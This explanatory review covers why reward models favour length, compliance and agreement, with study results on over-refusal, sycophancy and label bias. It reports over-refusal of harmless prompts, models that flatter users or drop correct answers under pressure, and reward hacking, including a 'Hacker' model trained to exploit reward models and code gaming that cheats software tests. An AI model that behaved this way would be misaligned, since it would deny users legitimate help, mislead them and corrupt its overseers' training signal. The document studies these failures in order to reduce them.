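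Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report that safety training often still makes language models refuse more harmless prompts. Their training method mixes harmless prompts with harmful ones so that the policy doesn't learn to refuse everything. On the harmless prompts, they average the scores from a Skywork reward model and a GPT-5-mini judge.

### What people prefer when a model declines

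Benchmarks treat refusing and complying as the only options. Zheng and colleagues studied five strategies, which allows a finer comparison. They also made it possible to vary the user's motive without changing the request.

The researchers first had GPT-4o generate neutral questions, each with a harmless motive and a malicious one. For example, someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions might be an IT specialist trying to protect an employer or a hacker trying to get past the defences. The researchers kept only the questions for which GPT-4o and at least five of six human annotators agreed on the motive. This left 45 questions, 20 of which they used in the user study.

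Each of the 480 participants took part in eight exchanges, four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one. Some participants received full compliance in the harmless exchanges and each of the four refusal strategies once in the malicious ones. The rest received the reverse. Participants rated every response on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

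| Response strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The motive made little difference to how participants rated full compliance. Adding up the coefficients gives an average satisfaction of about 5.7 with a harmless motive and 5.4 with a malicious one, compared with 4.1 for partial compliance whichever the motive. Even on ethical appropriateness, participants with a malicious motive rated full compliance at about 5.8 and a direct refusal at about 4.1.

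Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals than people with harmless ones, but this is doubtful. Their regression includes a variable for whether the response suited the motive. The motive and the response together already determine that variable's value, so the individual coefficients can't be interpreted separately. Adding the coefficients gives the opposite result for direct refusals, with an average satisfaction of 2.4 for malicious motives and 1.7 for harmless ones.

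These ratings are not evidence that people want chatbots to give dangerous instructions. The questions were neutral, and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content, so full compliance with the "hacker" meant a harmless overview of network security. The participants were all in the United States and were acting out assigned motives.

Users' reactions are a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' feedback in real conversations. To account for this problem, it uses a language model to check whether the response refused and whether the request was harmful. A refusal counts as correct if the request was harmful and as a false refusal if it was harmless.

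### Where reward models disagree

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same five kinds of response. GPT-4o acted as a judge and used a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers used 45 questions of their own and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. The evaluators scored the responses with no motive stated for the question, with a harmless motive and with a malicious one.

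On the neutral questions, most of the reward models favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless, and direct refusals or refusals with reasons when it was malicious. The request was the same in both cases, so a rule that always favours compliance can't explain the difference. These reward models distinguished between motives more sharply than the human participants did.

The reward models disagreed on the CASE-Bench requests, so the evidence does not show a uniform bias towards compliance. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter Tulu reward model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower.

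Their benchmark scores would not have predicted this disagreement. On the safety items of RewardBench 2, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.8% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the models that ranked full compliance lower, scores 96.9%. Both are based on Gemma 2 27B, so the base model can't account for the disagreement either.

The two tests may differ in how bad the compliant responses are. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their responses and instructed it to maintain ethical standards even when complying fully. Some of its answers may have been mild enough to deserve first place, unlike those that Malik and colleagues obtained from models with weak safeguards. A high rank for full compliance on CASE-Bench is therefore not always an error, although ignoring a malicious motive is harder to defend.

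Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four strategies that stop short of full compliance, even though participants liked it best. Several reward models ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious, although participants liked these least. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance, and they suggest that reward models are partly responsible. They didn't test this, since they did not train any language model on the reward models' scores.

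A low score for partial compliance may also be reasonable. The study defines partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that anything is missing. Participants still rated it slightly higher for transparency than a refusal with stated reasons.

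## Does the preference for compliance extend to agreeing with the user?

An early explanation for sycophancy was that people reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to score agreement highly, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to endorse false statements.

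In later measurements, some reward models scored agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them, but only on a minority of prompts. This preference seems largely separate from the compliance heuristic, although the two overlap when a user demands a different answer.

### Scoring agreement against correction

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from SycophancyEval to study two ways a user can express an opinion. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

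For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses with instructions in the system prompt to support the user's stance, and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the responses.

The reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better. Correction scored higher on the remaining 60–70% of prompts, so the models had not learned to always score agreement higher.

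The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The two system prompts could have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were small enough to score many responses with little compute, and Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger ones.

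### How optimisation amplifies a small advantage

To see what the optimal-policy formula does to sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that don't. Let p be the share of agreeing responses before optimisation. Let m₁ be the average of the formula's multiplier, exp(reward/β), among the agreeing responses, and m₀ the average among the others. After optimisation, the share of agreeing responses is:

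p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing response 0.2 points more than every correcting one. With β at 0.5, the share of agreeing responses rises to 27%. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their PPO runs, it rises to 93%. The increase is smaller if the starting model rarely agrees with the mistake. With β at 0.5, a starting share of 1% rises to 1.5%.

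When optimisation is weak (β is large), the group of responses with the higher average reward becomes more common. Strong optimisation gives more weight to rare, very high scores, which can reverse this. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15. If 20% of responses agree before optimisation, that share rises to 23% with β at 5 but falls to 8% with β at 0.5.

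Best-of-N sampling makes agreement more common if agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the reward model's ranking, and a larger N gives the top more weight.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction by separating the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher from those where it had scored correction higher. A different language model then generated N responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second. This is partly expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But the language model that generated the responses was not told to agree or correct, so the result shows that the measured advantage carries over to more natural text.

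The effect across all prompts depends on the balance between the two groups. A public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it was trained from. The researchers did not train this model on the three reward models' scores, so its sycophancy can't be attributed to those reward models.

### How labels create the advantage

As with compliance, a reward model can learn whether to favour agreement only from pairs that differ in whether the response agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair, then average over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly and the data is unlimited, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting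 responses.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% are so poor that their chance is 1%. Agreeing responses then win about 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because the poor responses lower the average more than the others raise it.

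Collecting opinions from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias towards agreeing with the user, because the favoured answer changes with the user's view. Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

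The researchers also derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt. When m₁ exceeds m₀, the correction subtracts a penalty of β × log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each response that endorses the false belief. In the example with a uniform advantage of 0.2 points, the penalty is exactly 0.2 and returns agreement to its original rate. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers did not train a policy with this penalty.

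### Sycophancy from data that look neutral

Preference data can make a model more sycophantic even if the labels don't favour agreement, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. In their test, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then objects, with wording that ranges from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." A switch to a wrong answer counts as sycophantic.

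The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model switched in about 12% of these exchanges before DPO and 32% afterwards. Most of the increase came from 125,000 preference pairs, nearly half of the DPO data. Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response in these pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The labels therefore recorded which model wrote each response, without anyone judging the text.

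On the same test, the larger Qwen model switched 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. A model trained only on their pairs switched 35% or 38% of the time (the paper gives both figures). When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, but the resulting model was also less accurate on the original questions. They repeated the training with other pairs of models, 15 in all. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' switching rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

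Blank and colleagues explain this through the reward that best predicts the labels. When one model writes all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, that reward is:

log(probability under the preferred model / probability under the rejected model)

Anything the preferred model does more often than the rejected one gets a higher score. If the preferred model backs down more often when users object, a policy trained on this reward can also back down more often, even if the training data contains no such exchanges.

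The experiments used DPO and six related methods, none of which uses a separate reward model. A reward model trained on the same pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss would have the same ideal solution. Whether it would also apply that solution to objections it had never seen is untested.

The data contained almost no exchanges like those in the test. Only 4% of the pairs were longer conversations, and the researchers found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A language model then judged how far each response in the dataset endorsed the user's stance. About 6% of responses showed agreement in both the preferred and the rejected group. When only one response in a pair endorsed a premise, it was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

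On Shapira and colleagues' account, these labels should have taught a model to correct mistakes. The increase in OLMo 3 therefore needs another explanation, though their account may still hold for datasets where raters do favour agreement.

The researchers could not trace the effect to a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible barely changed it, and training on just 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models was enough to produce a rate of 31%. Drawing responses from many models reduced the effect more. The OLMo 3 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of 23 models raised the rate only to 21%. The official DPO data for Tülu 3, another open model, also came from a pool, and training on it lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Training on new responses from the two Qwen models instead raised the rate to 27%.

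It is less clear that the trait being passed on is agreement. In the main test, the user rejects the model's answer without proposing another, so the model has no specific answer to agree with. Blank and colleagues also tried objections that named a wrong answer. The smaller Qwen model then switched 59% of the time and the larger one 54%, even though the smaller model had seemed a far less sycophantic teacher. OLMo 3 switched about 97% of the time both before and after DPO.

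The researchers see no problem for their conclusions because both tests ranked the models in mostly the same order. But the two models that wrote the most influential data were in opposite order on the two tests. DPO may have passed on a readiness to abandon an answer when challenged, rather than a general tendency to adopt the user's view.

### Is agreement a form of compliance?

When a user suggests an answer, a response that endorses it and one that corrects it both answer the question, so a bonus for compliance can't explain why a reward model prefers the response that agrees. On these prompts, the model must prefer either agreement itself or something that accompanies it, such as tone.

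The distinction between complying with a user and agreeing with them is less clear when the user objects to an answer. "Correct yourself immediately" is an instruction, and a model follows it by changing its answer. Blank and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often when challenged forcefully, which could reflect compliance, social pressure or both.

There is weak evidence that compliance and agreeing with the user can come from different parts of the training data. The filtering method that failed on sycophancy had worked in an earlier study on distractor-triggered compliance, where removing 30,000 examples reduced the behaviour by 63%.

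Sycophancy may combine several traits. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish giving way to pressure from ignoring evidence. A user who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure, while one who explains how the body processes a drug supplies evidence. A good assistant should resist pressure but respond to evidence. They argue that a single reward score does not distinguish the two failures, since a response can score highly despite either.

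In one study, training language models with a five-term reward, including one term for resisting pressure and another for following the evidence, reduced their tendency to adopt a suggested wrong answer on SycophancyEval by up to 17 percentage points. The result suggests that training can separately target yielding to pressure and disregarding evidence, but it doesn't establish how ordinary reward models represent these failures.

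None of these studies scored responses in which compliance and agreement varied independently.

### Do length and sycophancy share a cause?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) proposes a common explanation for the biases towards length and agreement. Reducing a complex judgement to one number loses information but preserves easily recognised features such as length and agreement. A policy can then raise its score more easily by exploiting them than by improving its answers. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't imply that a reward model uses the same internal feature for both biases.

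Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores by exploiting a reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They measured the Auditor's success as the probability that it ranks a genuine response above an exploit, which would be 0.5 if it guessed.

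An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length exploits, or the reverse, scored 0.75–0.77, close to its score on the exploit it was trained on. It scored only 0.55–0.62 when transferring to or from code gaming, in which a model cheats on software tests. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the reward model's representations, where code gaming forms a separate cluster.

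If length and sycophancy exploits lie close together, one detector could help catch both. Their closeness would not show that the same training pairs caused both biases or that the reward model has a single feature for them. The Auditor's genuine examples came from a preference dataset, while its exploits came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it may have learned to recognise heavily optimised text. The sycophantic responses could also have been longer.

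Beigi and colleagues also used the Auditor's estimates during training to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. An Auditor trained only on length lowered the policy's sycophancy rate from 72% to 42%, and one trained only on sycophancy cut the average response from 347 tokens to 178. A shared cause would explain both results, but the same objection applies, because an Auditor that penalises any heavily optimised text would also produce them.

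The Hacker's own behaviour is less consistent with a shared cause. Training it to exploit length raised its sycophancy rate only from 36% to 42%, while training it on code gaming raised the rate to 59%.

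## Is the fault in the reward model or in the judgements it learns from?

A reward model may be right to score longer, more compliant or more agreeable answers higher, if those answers are better. Or the people or language models that label the pairs of answers may favour these traits for bad reasons, and the reward model reproduces their error. Or the labels may be sound on average, but the reward model turns a mild pattern in them into a strong preference. The evidence points to different explanations for length, compliance and agreement.

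### Longer answers that carry more information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Quality rises with their sum. On this account, length improves an answer only by making room for information.

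The researchers tested this explanation on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrote the standard answers and also acted as the judge. When the researchers pasted the same answer three times, which added length but no information, the result won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers GPT-4 wrote to be thorough won, and those it wrote to be brief lost.

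Human evaluators mostly agreed with GPT-4. For them, concise answers beat the standard ones 10.8% of the time and detailed answers 61.6%, compared with 16.0% and 65.8% for GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the standard answers with ones of similar length to the answer under test, the human figures moved to 29.6% and 56.0%, so length differences accounted for much of the gap between concise and detailed answers but not all of it.

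Ten public reward models ranked the answers in the same order, with average scores of 1.2 for concise, 3.2 for standard and 4.1 for detailed answers. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias in the reward models. But people ranked the answers in the same order, and the researchers' own theory attributes that order to the amount of information in the answers. Scores for the repeated and padded answers would have been a better test of bias.

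The theory is also hard to refute. If a longer answer wins, its extra words can be counted as information, and if it loses, the same words can be said to have made it less desirable. The entropy measurements make this somewhat harder to do, but unpredictable text is not always useful. The study also includes a case in which length misled GPT-4 as a judge. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it preferred a redundant answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

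### Errors in the labels

When a language model labels the pairs, its preference for longer responses can end up in the training data. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's choices with the human labels in Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer response, but much less often with people who had preferred the shorter one. On the researchers' measure of this gap, where zero means equal agreement in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43. The human labellers also tended to prefer longer responses, but less strongly than GPT-4.

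Noise in the human labels may explain part of the gap. If longer responses are usually better, pairs in which someone chose the shorter one are more likely to be mislabelled, and even a perfect judge would disagree with the wrong labels. *AudioJudge* (2025) reduces this problem by using pairs of spoken answers that people rated as ties. All the AI judges in the study still favoured the longer answer. The tied answers may have differed in content, but people saw no overall advantage in the longer one.

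Written instructions don't reliably prevent errors of this kind. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. They turned it into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of responses on the criteria and, with the constitution as guidance, ranked the same responses. The researchers then fitted a simple reward to each model's rankings:

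reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

Each weight shows how much a behaviour raises or lowers the reward if the other scores stay the same. To score sycophancy, the grader compared a response with new responses to a version of the prompt that left out the user's opinion.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings therefore favoured sycophantic responses despite the constitution. Its weight may partly reflect an appealing quality that accompanies sycophancy but isn't covered by the criteria. But the reward is a weighted sum, so the cause can't be a hidden shortcut inside a neural reward model. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the policies they trained depended less on the user's opinion. For example, the policies' ratings of the same poem differed less between users who said they liked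 it and users who said they disliked it.

The study also tested the effect of deliberate errors in the labels. The researchers flipped a growing share of labels so that job recommendations matching gender stereotypes won, and trained ordinary neural reward models on these labels. They then fine-tuned policies on responses that the reward models selected. As the share of flipped labels grew, the policies recommended more stereotypical jobs. They also recommended more stereotypical films, although the flipped labels concerned only jobs. Ordinary reward models can evidently pass on an error in the labels and extend it to new subjects, though this experiment did not involve length or compliance.

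The best evidence on compliance comes from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which analysed seven preference datasets. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break the difference between two responses into a few recognisable features. It then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

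In votes from LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. In the pairs that showed this feature most strongly, most refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and they often lost to an unsafe response. The HH data showed the opposite preference, as engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points.

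Movva and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena votes. It got 8.9% of the safety items in RewardBench 2 right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the anti-refusal feature most strongly and trained again. Accuracy on the safety items rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in the benchmark's other categories.

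Changing only the labels therefore removed much of the error, so a large part of the fault lies in the votes. These items don't test for over-refusal, so the result doesn't show that the new reward model handles refusals well.

### Why comparisons alone can't decide

Several explanations can fit the same labels. Suppose that a rater's log-odds of preferring response A to response B are:

[q(A) − q(B)] + b × [length(A) − length(B)]

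Here q is a response's true quality, length is in hundreds of words, and b is the rater's unjustified taste for length. Two different cases give every label the same probability. In one, each extra hundred words improves a response by 0.5 points and the rater is unbiased, so b is 0. In the other, the extra words add nothing, but b is 0.5. A reward model learns only the sum of quality and bias, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters will not separate them. Separating them requires evidence about quality from another source, such as a check of whether the answers are correct.

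Comparisons can also fail to show which feature the raters care about. Suppose that in every training pair the better response has exactly one more useful fact and 100 more words. A reward model could give 1 point per fact, 1 point per 100 words, or half a point for each, and all three scoring rules would predict the labels equally well. But they would give 100 words of padding 0, 1 and 0.5 points respectively. More pairs with the same pattern would not show which rule matches the raters' preferences. That would require pairs in which the number of useful facts and the length vary separately.

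Lamparth and colleagues argue that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Reward models trained on identical data can be about equally accurate and still prefer different responses. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. For the two tasks with preference data, summarisation and dialogue, accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time, though some of those choices may have been near-ties.

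*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from one base model on the same data. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. The models differed by more than a constant shift, which would have been harmless.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Pairs of responses that differ in length but not in content provide more informative evidence. If careful readers find the longer version no better but the reward model scores it higher, the extra score doesn't reflect quality. The people who labelled the training data could then judge the same pairs. If they also prefer the longer version, the fault is in their judgements; otherwise, it is in the reward model.

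Such pairs are difficult to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that a language model asked to change one feature usually changes others too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos while rewriting, so a comparison of the original with the rewrite includes the effect of the corrections.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a short response, the calculation would be:

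effect of length = score(lengthened version) − score(lengthened version, shortened again)

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the effect of corrected typos cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many responses is accurate under two assumptions: side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening tends to add content and shortening tends to remove it.

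In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare reward models with people. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

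The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. They tended to favour exaggerated features that people slightly disfavoured. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with being the reward models' choice and −0.12 with being the human choice.

The averages hide large differences between features:

- **Length:** the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, a moderate lean.
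- **Lists:** they preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models chose the sycophantic version no more often than people did, although they often disagreed about which pairs.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Labels from such judges could therefore introduce a bias that human labels would not. However, sycophancy in this study includes flattering a user for asking a good question, which is different from endorsing a false belief.

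To trace the preferences back to the labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. A response was preferred 65.5% of the time when it alone was formatted as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it alone used jargon. They conclude that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

The percentages alone don't establish this because, like the correlations between length and score, they don't show how large the bonus is. A bonus of about 0.18 points would match the jargon imbalance, but it would make the reward model prefer the response with jargon in every pair that differed in nothing else. If three human raters each had the same slight leaning, a majority would prefer jargon in only 57% of those pairs. A reward model can therefore look far more biased than people without having learned too large a bonus, and the size of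 the score gap would show whether the bonus is too large.

This objection can't explain why people and reward models had opposite preferences on average. But the raters were not the people who had labelled the training data, so raters and labellers may have had different tastes.

The length pairs don't quite hold content fixed either. In the study's example, a short answer about exercise mentions the heart, muscles and stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader might reasonably prefer it for the extra detail, so the 60.1% figure doesn't measure the preference for padding.

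Repetition is a cruder test, but it lengthens an answer without adding content. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made answers longer by repeating items in a list. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the repetitive answer in more than 90% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in fewer than 10%. Judges therefore differ greatly in how much they favour length for its own sake, so the choice of judge affects what a reward model can learn from the labels.

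The reinforcement learning experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues give the clearest sign that the labels are not the only problem. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so the labels showed no overall preference for them. After training with three of the five reward models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. The reward models had apparently learned to score lists, or something that comes with them, higher than the labels justified, and optimisation then magnified the advantage. For summaries, the labels favoured longer texts only slightly, but a policy trained on the average score of five reward models wrote summaries twice as long as before.

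## Why does training give weight to features that do not make an answer better?

The pairwise loss falls whenever a reward model uses a feature that helps predict the labels. Moya and colleagues showed that when the score is a simple weighted sum, the weight on a spurious feature depends on a few averages over the training pairs. Their algebra also shows when that weight should be zero, which helps identify what else must go wrong when it isn't.

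### The weights that fit the pairs best

Suppose a response has two features, quality and length, and its score is:

score = w_q × quality + w_l × length

For each pair, let d_q be the preferred response's quality minus the rejected response's quality, and let d_l be the same difference in length. The score gap between the two responses is w_q × d_q + w_l × d_l.

Moya and colleagues analyse DPO. For a linear score, the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(β × gap), where σ is the logistic function, the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and the weights measure the change from the starting model. A linear Bradley-Terry reward model has the same loss, with β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the result also applies to it.

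On a single pair, a training step moves the two weights in proportion to:

β × (1 − P) × (d_q, d_l)

P is the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. Near the start of training, the gap is small and the logistic curve is almost straight, so P is about 1/2 + β × gap / 4. Substituting this and averaging over all the pairs gives the average push on the weights:

(β / 2) × μ − (β² / 4) × M × w

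Here w stands for the two weights and μ for the mean differences in quality and length. M is the second-moment matrix, which contains the averages of d_q², d_l² and d_q × d_l. At the very first step the weights are zero and only the part with μ remains, so length gains weight immediately if preferred responses are longer on average. As the weights grow, the part with M pushes back. The two parts balance when:

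M × w = (2 / β) × μ

If the averages of d_q² and d_l² are both 1, the weight on length works out as:

w_l = (2 / β) × (mean d_l − c × mean d_q) / (1 − c²)

The number c is the average of d_q × d_l. It is close to the ordinary correlation between the two differences when their means are small.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature gains weight in this result. The feature can differ on average between preferred and rejected responses, as length does here because preferred responses are longer on average. It can also correlate with core features, which they describe as weight leaking from the core features into the spurious one.

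The word "leaking" can mislead, because c has a minus sign. If longer answers tend to be better, quality explains some of the extra length of preferred responses, so the weight on length goes down. Length gets a positive weight only if preferred responses are longer than expected given their quality.

### Four sets of training pairs

Let β be 1 and the mean quality difference be 0.1. With a difference this small, the preferred response is the better one in only about 54% of pairs, if the differences are roughly normally distributed. The table gives the weights for four combinations of correlation and mean length difference. The last two columns show the score gap on unseen pairs where the better answer is 1 higher on quality and either 3 lower or 3 higher on length. A negative gap means the model scores the worse answer higher.

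| Correlation | Mean length difference | Weights (quality, length) | Gap if the better answer is 3 shorter | Gap if the better answer is 3 longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2, 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.133, 0.133 | −0.267 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.267, −0.133 | 0.667 | −0.133 |

When length and quality are uncorrelated and the mean length difference is half the quality difference, the model gives length half as much weight as quality. That is enough to make it reject a better answer that is 3 units shorter. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same mean length difference, the model gives length no weight and ranks both unseen pairs correctly. If the mean length difference rises to 0.1, the model gives the two features equal weight and again rejects the better, shorter answer.

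In the bottom row, preferred responses are on average no longer than rejected ones, so a developer who checked the labels for length bias would find none. The model still learns to penalise length. Better answers tend to be longer in this data, so preferred responses would be longer too unless the labels favoured the shorter of two equally good answers. This model handles the short answer easily but rejects the long one.

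The formula is accurate only for small score gaps. According to Moya and colleagues, the straight-line approximation to the logistic curve is off by less than 0.02 for gaps up to 1, but by nearly 0.12 at a gap of 2. In their tests with larger gaps, the formula underestimated the spurious weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor corrected the mismatch, so the relative weights of the features were still about right.

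The same algebra applies to any other feature, not just length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as the same kind of shortcut. For compliance, however, the bonus for attempting a task can be several points (3.9 in the earlier example), which is far outside the range where the approximation gives reliable numbers.

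### When the labels depend only on quality

Moya and colleagues assume that spurious features do not themselves affect people's preferences, which they call invariance. They prove that if either channel is open, the spurious weight is still "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero for all but a few exceptional combinations of means and correlations.

Invariance tends to produce such an exception. Suppose the labels depend only on quality, and the expected length difference is half the quality difference. Preferred responses then have a mean length advantage of 0.05, half their mean quality advantage of 0.1. The second row of the table shows this case, where the weight on length is zero.

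In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a similar result for ordinary linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of choosing between two responses. If the labels depend only on the core feature and training does not regularise the weights, then on average the fitted model does not rely on the spurious feature, however strongly the two features are correlated.

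So the two channels alone can't explain why a reward model trained on sound labels would reward length. In the other three rows of the table, the weight on length reflects something the labels reward or punish even when answers are equally good. Real labels often do this. In the Skywork preference data, surface cues predict the chosen response, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). But a spurious feature can also gain weight when the labels are sound.

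Developers often add a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to prevent overfitting. Bombari and Mondelli show that this penalty is enough to bring back reliance on the spurious feature, because spreading the weight over two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. In the second row of the table, a penalty that adds 0.5 to each diagonal entry of M changes the weights from (0.2, 0) to (0.125, 0.025). Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature, and where a stronger penalty would increase that reliance. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data would therefore unknowingly choose a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature.

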